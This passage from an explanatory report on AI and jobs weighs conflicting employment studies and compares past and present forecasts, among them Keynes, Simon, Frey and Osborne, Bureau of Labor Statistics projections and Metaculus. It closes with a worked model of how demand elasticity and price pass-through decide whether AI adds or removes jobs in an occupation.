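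Other findings contradict each other. The payroll records and the national survey can't both be accurate about young people's jobs in education and health care. Studies also conflict on whether remote work explains much of the fall in junior hiring or very little of it.

The Danish result is the hardest to fit with the view that AI caused the decline in young people's employment. Either something else caused the decline, or AI affects hiring even at firms that have not formally adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard can't tell from their data which is true. Their finding covers only the first two years of chatbots, so it isn't evidence that agents had no effect in 2026.

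### Growing demand or slow adoption?

If employment has not changed, customers may have bought enough extra output to keep everyone busy, or firms may have used AI too little or too badly to save much labour. In the second case, AI's effect on jobs is still to come and could be positive or negative.

Employment figures can't tell these apart, but other figures could.

| | Demand has grown | AI has saved little labour so far |
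|---|---|---|
| Employment | unchanged | unchanged |
| Output per hour | up | unchanged |
| Price, compared with other prices | down | unchanged |
| Quantity sold | up | unchanged |

None of the main studies has these figures. Humlum and Vestergaard know which workers use AI and how those workers' pay changed, but their records of firms' revenue stop in 2022. ADP's records don't identify the firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't find out which ones use AI. Job advertisements contain nothing about sales. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal data as frequent records of every worker's age and occupation. Those records would show how large the decline among young people is, but not why total employment has held up.

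Researchers lack data on hours worked, quantities sold and prices for the same firms, and on when each firm reorganised its work around AI rather than when it first bought a subscription. They could start with services that have a natural unit, such as words translated, tax returns filed or customer calls answered. Software is much harder to measure because researchers have to decide how much better each new version of a program is. The data would also need to cover all the firms in a market, so that researchers don't mistake sales taken from a rival for new demand.

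Price data would be especially useful because there is already a hint that demand may not grow much. The firms Genre and Parpais surveyed do not expect their selling prices to fall significantly over the next three years. If they are right, pass-through will be low, and lower prices will attract few new customers. Demand could still grow if firms used the savings to offer something better at the same price, but the quantity sold might not show this.

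Comparing whole places, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with cities that switched to dial telephones, would capture jobs that appear in other trades. This is difficult with AI because it arrived almost everywhere at once, but people use it more in some places than in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted American states by how much their residents use Claude. In the states that use it most, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 19 per cent, and the decline is smallest in the states that use it least. States with heavy AI use also tend to have more technology firms, so the pattern may partly reflect the end of that industry's hiring boom. Comparing states also leaves out effects that AI has on all of them, such as making a service cheaper across the country.

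## How past forecasts fared and how to make better ones

Economists may need years to work out what AI has done to employment so far. Older forecasts are easier to judge, because enough time has passed to compare them with what happened. Several of the most famous ones claimed something different from what people now remember.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

Keynes expected "technological unemployment" to pass, though people often quote the phrase as a warning of mass joblessness. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he wrote that it arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that by 2030 living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high as in his day, and that people might then share out the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks.

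Keynes's prediction about living standards required growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year, and he made it conditional on no important wars or population growth. Both happened, but the prediction has held up, since British income per head has already risen more than fourfold. His prediction of a fifteen-hour week failed, as full-time workers in rich countries still work more than thirty hours.

Keynes predicted a short working week because he thought people would soon satisfy their "absolute" needs, the ones they feel whatever their neighbours have, and would then prefer free time to more goods. Markets for single products such as cloth and steel did become saturated, but households moved their spending to other things. Unequal incomes may also help explain why the short week hasn't arrived. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s,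 and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. People whose pay has hardly risen can't afford to halve their hours, so long working weeks are weak evidence that wants are endless.

### Simon on machines that can do any work

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do", according to Chicago Booth Review. But he did not expect mass unemployment. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that American unemployment was below 4 per cent and falling after half a century of rapid technical progress. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment, and called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and nuclear weapons.

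Simon relied on the principle of comparative advantage. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* gives his version, in which people and machines each do what they are relatively better at, so both can be fully employed even if machines are more productive at everything. Suppose a robot can write ten reports or cook four meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook two meals. The robot gives up 2.5 reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. If robots are scarce, they should write and people should cook.

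But the principle does not guarantee good pay. If anyone can rent another robot for $4 an hour, a robot's labour adds $1 to the cost of a meal. A person who cooks two meals an hour then can't earn more than $2 an hour.

Hinton was roughly right about what machines would do with scans but wrong about radiologists' jobs. Simon was wrong that machines would be able to do all human work by 1985, but he was mostly right about jobs. Most people who wanted jobs had them, though American unemployment passed 10 per cent in the recession of the early 1980s. This does not confirm his argument about jobs, because the machines he thought people could work alongside never arrived.

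In 1960, Simon made a more specific forecast about what companies would be like in 1985. He wrote that people would keep their greatest advantage over machines in flexible problem solving, in flexible use of their senses and hands, and in having legs that let them use these abilities on rough ground. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that the 1960 predictions hold up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI.

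### What the 47 per cent meant

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. Many people took this for a forecast of job losses. *Oops* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, for example, mocks the study for estimating that 47 per cent of jobs "would likely be eliminated by technology over the next 20 years".

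Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations in O\*NET, a database that describes what each job involves. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if it could not.

They then picked nine O\*NET ratings that measure what was hard for machines. Three concern perception and manipulation, such as finger dexterity, two concern creative intelligence, such as originality, and four concern social intelligence, such as persuasion. A statistical program learned how these ratings were related to the labels in the 70 occupations, then used that pattern to give all 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 employed 47 per cent of workers, and those below 0.3 employed 33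 per cent. The famous 47 per cent figure therefore includes every worker in an occupation at 0.71 but none in an occupation at 0.69.

To test the program, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It scored nearly 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. This is evidence that the researchers labelled occupations consistently, but it doesn't show that the labels were correct, because if the researchers misjudged what machines could do, the program learned the same misjudgement.

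Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any extra demand that higher productivity might bring. But readers had some reason to take the paper as a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne also wrote that the jobs they rated as high risk could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two", and that computers were likely to replace most workers in transport and logistics.

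*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared the scores with changes in employment from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by 3 per cent in the average high-risk occupation and by 6 per cent in the average medium-risk one, and low-risk occupations did better than both. The high-risk group included telemarketers, whose number fell by 51 per cent, and drivers of forklifts and similar trucks, whose number rose by 28 per cent.

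These averages are fragile because they cover only 70 occupations, all from lists of the jobs for which Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, is most or least useful. Each occupation also seems to count equally, whatever its size. The number of fashion and other models rose by 131 per cent, and leaving out this small occupation would change the high-risk average from a fall of 3 per cent to a fall of about 6. The risk categories may help to predict which groups of jobs do worse, but they are a poor guide to any single occupation.

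The forecast of what machines could do also went wrong. Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that machines would take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades, but AI has since become good at writing, illustration and music. Broady and colleagues note that many of the jobs for which Copilot is now most useful, such as writing and editing, once looked relatively safe from automation. Yet employment in the jobs most suitable for AI grew by 4 per cent from 2019 to 2024, while it fell by about 1 per cent in the least suitable.

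Ten years after the original paper, Frey and Osborne published a reappraisal. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, they thought generative AI had widened the scope for automation, but expected firms to mostly keep a person involved because the systems can produce false information. They also expected creative workers to face more competition and perhaps lower pay.

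### How accurate official projections have been

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes figures for hundreds of occupations, so its record is easier to check. Metro US's *Why Bank Tellers Won’t Become Extinct Any Time Soon* gives the bureau's projection that the number of bank tellers would fall about 8 per cent, from 520,000 in 2014 to 480,000 in 2024. The count for 2024 was 347,400, a fall of 33 per cent. The bureau predicted the direction correctly, but more than four times as many jobs were lost as it had projected.

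In its latest projection, the Bureau of Labor Statistics again expects a slow decline in the number of bank tellers, of 13 per cent between 2025 and 2035, or about 1.4 per cent a year. Between 2014 and 2024 the number fell by 4 per cent a year. At that pace there would be about 227,000 tellers in 2035, rather than the projected 294,500. The bureau gives good reasons for a further decline, but they do not explain why it should slow so much. It might slow if the customers who still visit branches are the hardest to move online.

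The Bureau of Labor Statistics does better on the whole labour market. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* covers the same decade, 2014 to 2024, and finds that the bureau correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86 per cent of the time. That is only slightly better than predicting growth for every group, which would have been right 82 per cent of the time because 18 of the 22 major groups grew.

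The evaluation also compares the projections with a naïve model, in which every occupation keeps its share of all jobs. For detailed occupations, the errors in those shares add up to 19.6 percentage points for the bureau and 21.1 for the naïve model. Each misplaced job counts twice in these sums, once in the occupation where it was projected and once in the occupation where it actually was, so the bureau misplaced about 9.8 per cent of jobs and the naïve model about 10.6 per cent. The bureau's research on industries and technology reduced the error by only about 7 per cent.

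Most of the improvement came from a few groups. The bureau was far more accurate than the naïve model for production workers, office staff and health professionals, but less accurate for healthcare support and transport workers.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics was further off on the total, projecting average growth of 6.5 per cent when the actual figure was 12.9 per cent. It attributes the error to the recovery from the Great Recession and the expansion after the pandemic, neither of which its method is designed to predict. According to its *Projections Evaluations Homepage*, the bureau did not evaluate its labour-force and economy-wide projections for that decade, so it is hard to say how much of the error came from them.

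Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had predicted broad trends fairly well but was not getting better at it, despite fifty years of practice. Rosenthal ran the bureau's projections office.

### How official projections treat AI

The bureau assumes that technology will change the economy at the same pace as in the past. *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) explains that technology has usually taken longer to displace workers than technologists expect. The bureau then adjusts its figures for occupations where it sees convincing evidence of an effect. It expects total employment to grow by 3.1 per cent between 2024 and 2034. These are some of its figures for occupations that AI affects.

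| Occupation | Projected change, 2024–34 | What the bureau expects |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −5.1% | AI assesses photographs of damage |
| Medical transcriptionists | −4.9% | AI turns speech into text |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +0.2% | AI reviews contracts and does research |
| Graphic designers | +2.1% | AI speeds up first drafts |
| Radiologists | +2.7% | AI raises efficiency, but demand for healthcare grows |

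The projections for 2025 to 2035 use the same approach. BLS expects total employment to grow by 3.5 per cent, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million. It expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 4.0 per cent, or 752,100, and computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3 per cent. It also expects AI to add jobs, for example in data centres and in the power stations that supply them. The bureau warns that if technology advances much faster than before, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

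The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* defends the assumption that technology will change jobs at its historical pace, arguing that employers and workers need time to fit a new technology into their work. But an average pace may hide sudden changes in single occupations, as it did for tellers.

An early check covers 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that the bureau flagged as exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 0.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). The small overall decline combines heavy losses among customer service representatives with growth among medical secretaries.

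### Current forecasts, from a warning to a betting crowd

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years. People will be able to check his warning because it gives figures and a time frame. The headline figures alone do not include estimates of prices or demand.

The warning also needs an explanation of how losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would raise unemployment to 20 per cent. Suppose that these jobs are a tenth of all jobs and that unemployment starts at 4.5 per cent. If half of them disappeared and none of the workers found other work, unemployment would rise to roughly 9.5 per cent. To reach 20 per cent, many other people would have to lose their jobs too, for instance because the first group spent less.

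Economists expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a strong forecasting record and 401 members of the public, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected AI to improve substantially by 2030. The median forecast was for economic growth of 2.5 per cent a year, against 2.0 per cent in typical official and private forecasts, and a small fall in labour force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work. That fall was about as large as an ageing population would cause anyway.

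The economists surveyed also made forecasts for different rates of AI progress. HCAMag reports their forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, compared with 62.6 per cent in 2025.

| AI progress | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Slow | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 55.0% (range 45.5% to 61.0%) |

Going from slow to rapid progress lowers the middle forecast by 4.2 points, but within the rapid case alone, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 15.5 points. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if we knew how good AI will become. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* explains that economists who agree about AI's progress still disagree about how quickly it will spread, whether new jobs will replace old ones and how governments will respond.

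Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts, are more pessimistic about jobs than the bureau. In June 2026, the median forecast in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* was that total American employment would rise 1 per cent by 2027, then fall to 0.5 per cent below its starting level by 2030 and 4 per cent below by 2035. If both forecasts start from 2025, the gap between them in 2035 is about 13 million jobs. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that forecasters expected the most exposed occupations to shrink 17.2 per cent and the least exposed to grow 4.6 per cent.

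One Metaculus forecaster made an argument about diffusion, attributing the delay to the limits of the technology and slow adoption but adding that competitive pressure from the heaviest users could speed up the change. The table shows which steps in the chain each forecaster specified.

| Forecaster | What machines can do | Speed | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | output per person rises four to eight times | a century | people want more free time | fifteen-hour week |
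| Simon | any human work | 20 years | people spend higher incomes | no mass unemployment |
| Frey and Osborne | all the tasks of occupations with 47% of jobs | perhaps 10–20 years | none | none |
| BLS | improvement at the historical pace | gradual | estimates by industry, with full employment | +3.5% jobs by 2035 |
| Amodei | much entry-level office work | five years | no figure | 10–20% unemployment |
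| Surveyed economists | three scenarios | up to each respondent | up to each respondent | 55–59% participation in 2050 |
| Metaculus forecasters | varies by occupation | slow at first | no common figure | −4% jobs by 2035 |

### A forecast with its assumptions written down

Here is a forecast for an imaginary occupation. AI raises output per worker by 50 per cent, wages are 60 per cent of the cost of the product, and sellers pass on the whole saving. Each unit now takes 1 ÷ 1.5, or two thirds, of the labour it took before. The price falls from 1 to 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.667) = 0.8. With a constant price elasticity of demand ε, employment as a multiple of its old level is

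employment = price^(−ε) ÷ 1.5

The third column of the table gives the results. The other columns change one assumption at a time.

| Elasticity of demand | Output per worker +20% | Output per worker +50% | Output per worker +100% | +50%, half the saving passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.46 | 0.91 |

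With a 50 per cent productivity gain, the occupation can lose a quarter of its jobs or gain almost a third, depending on the elasticity of demand. Employment grows only if the elasticity is above about 1.8. If sellers pass on only half the saving, the price falls to 0.9 of its original level and the elasticity must be above about 3.8, so employment falls in every row of the table's column for this case. The same column applies if sellers pass on the whole saving and wages are only 30 per cent of the cost.

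At an elasticity of 2, employment rises by 2 to 4 per cent whether AI raises output per worker by 20, 50 or 100 per cent. Whether the occupation gains or loses jobs depends on the elasticity, pass-through and the labour share of cost, and forecasters usually have poor estimates of at least one of these.

The speed of the gain can also determine whether employment rises or falls. Suppose the elasticity is 1 and demand would have grown by 2 per cent a year without AI. If the 50 per cent gain takes ten years, employment ends at 0.83 × 1.22, or 1.02 times its old level. If it takes three years, employment ends at 0.88 times its old level.

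A forecaster who knows little about demand could treat the eight combinations of elasticity and pass-through in the two 50 per cent columns as equally likely. Employment then falls by 11 per cent on average, but the results range from −30 to +30 per cent, and employment rises in two of the eight cases. A student choosing a career would learn much more from that full forecast than from the statement "AI will cut these jobs by 11 per cent".

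### Finding the missing numbers

Forecasters can estimate elasticity from earlier price changes. For a change of any size,

elasticity = log(new quantity ÷ old quantity) ÷ log(old price ÷ new price)

Suppose the price of having a lawyer write a will fell by 10 per cent, and lawyers then wrote 15 per cent more of them. The formula gives an elasticity of 1.33. But if the number of wills would have grown by 5 per cent anyway, the lower price accounts for an increase of only 9.5 per cent, and the elasticity is 0.86. The best evidence therefore comes from price changes that had nothing to do with demand, such as a new limit on fees, and from comparing places where the price changed with places where it did not.

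If there is no such price change, a forecaster can look for unmet demand. It is more useful to ask people why they don't buy a service than to ask existing customers whether they would like more of it. Waiting lists are weaker evidence than they appear, because clearing a one-month backlog of scans adds about a twelfth to a single year's work. Lasting growth has to come from patients whose doctors would not otherwise have ordered a scan.

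Forecasters also need to ask whether customers could get the result without the worker. In the table, employment rises by 4 per cent with an elasticity of 2 and full pass-through. If customers use AI to do a fifth of the work themselves, employment instead falls by 17 per cent.

In 2016, before most of the decline in teller jobs, a forecaster who asked why bank customers still came to the branch would have found that many were trying not to. A Metro US article cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 84 per cent of account holders had spoken to a teller at a branch in the past year, which made the job look safe. But the article also cites research by the consulting firm Bain, which found that 42 per cent of younger customers who often visited a teller had first tried to do their banking some other way. Of all the customers who failed to complete a transaction digitally, more than a third blamed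 technical problems, which banks could fix.

A forecast should include a range, a date and a simple model for comparison. For occupations, the bureau's naïve model is a good choice because it requires no research. A forecaster who isn't more accurate than that model over several years and many occupations has not learned much from studying the technology.

A forecaster can choose prices and sales in advance as early signs of whether the forecast is right. In the imaginary occupation, the forecaster might expect an elasticity of 2 and full pass-through, and plan to check when output per worker has risen by 20 per cent. By then the price should have fallen by 10 per cent and sales should have risen by about 23 per cent, after allowing for any growth that would have happened anyway. If the price has fallen by only 5 per cent, sellers are keeping half of the saving, and forecast employment after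 the full 50 per cent gain drops from 1.04 to 0.82 times its old level. If the price has fallen by 10 per cent but sales have risen by only 11 per cent, the elasticity is about 1 and the forecast drops to 0.83. Both signs would appear while employment was still within about 10 per cent of its old level.
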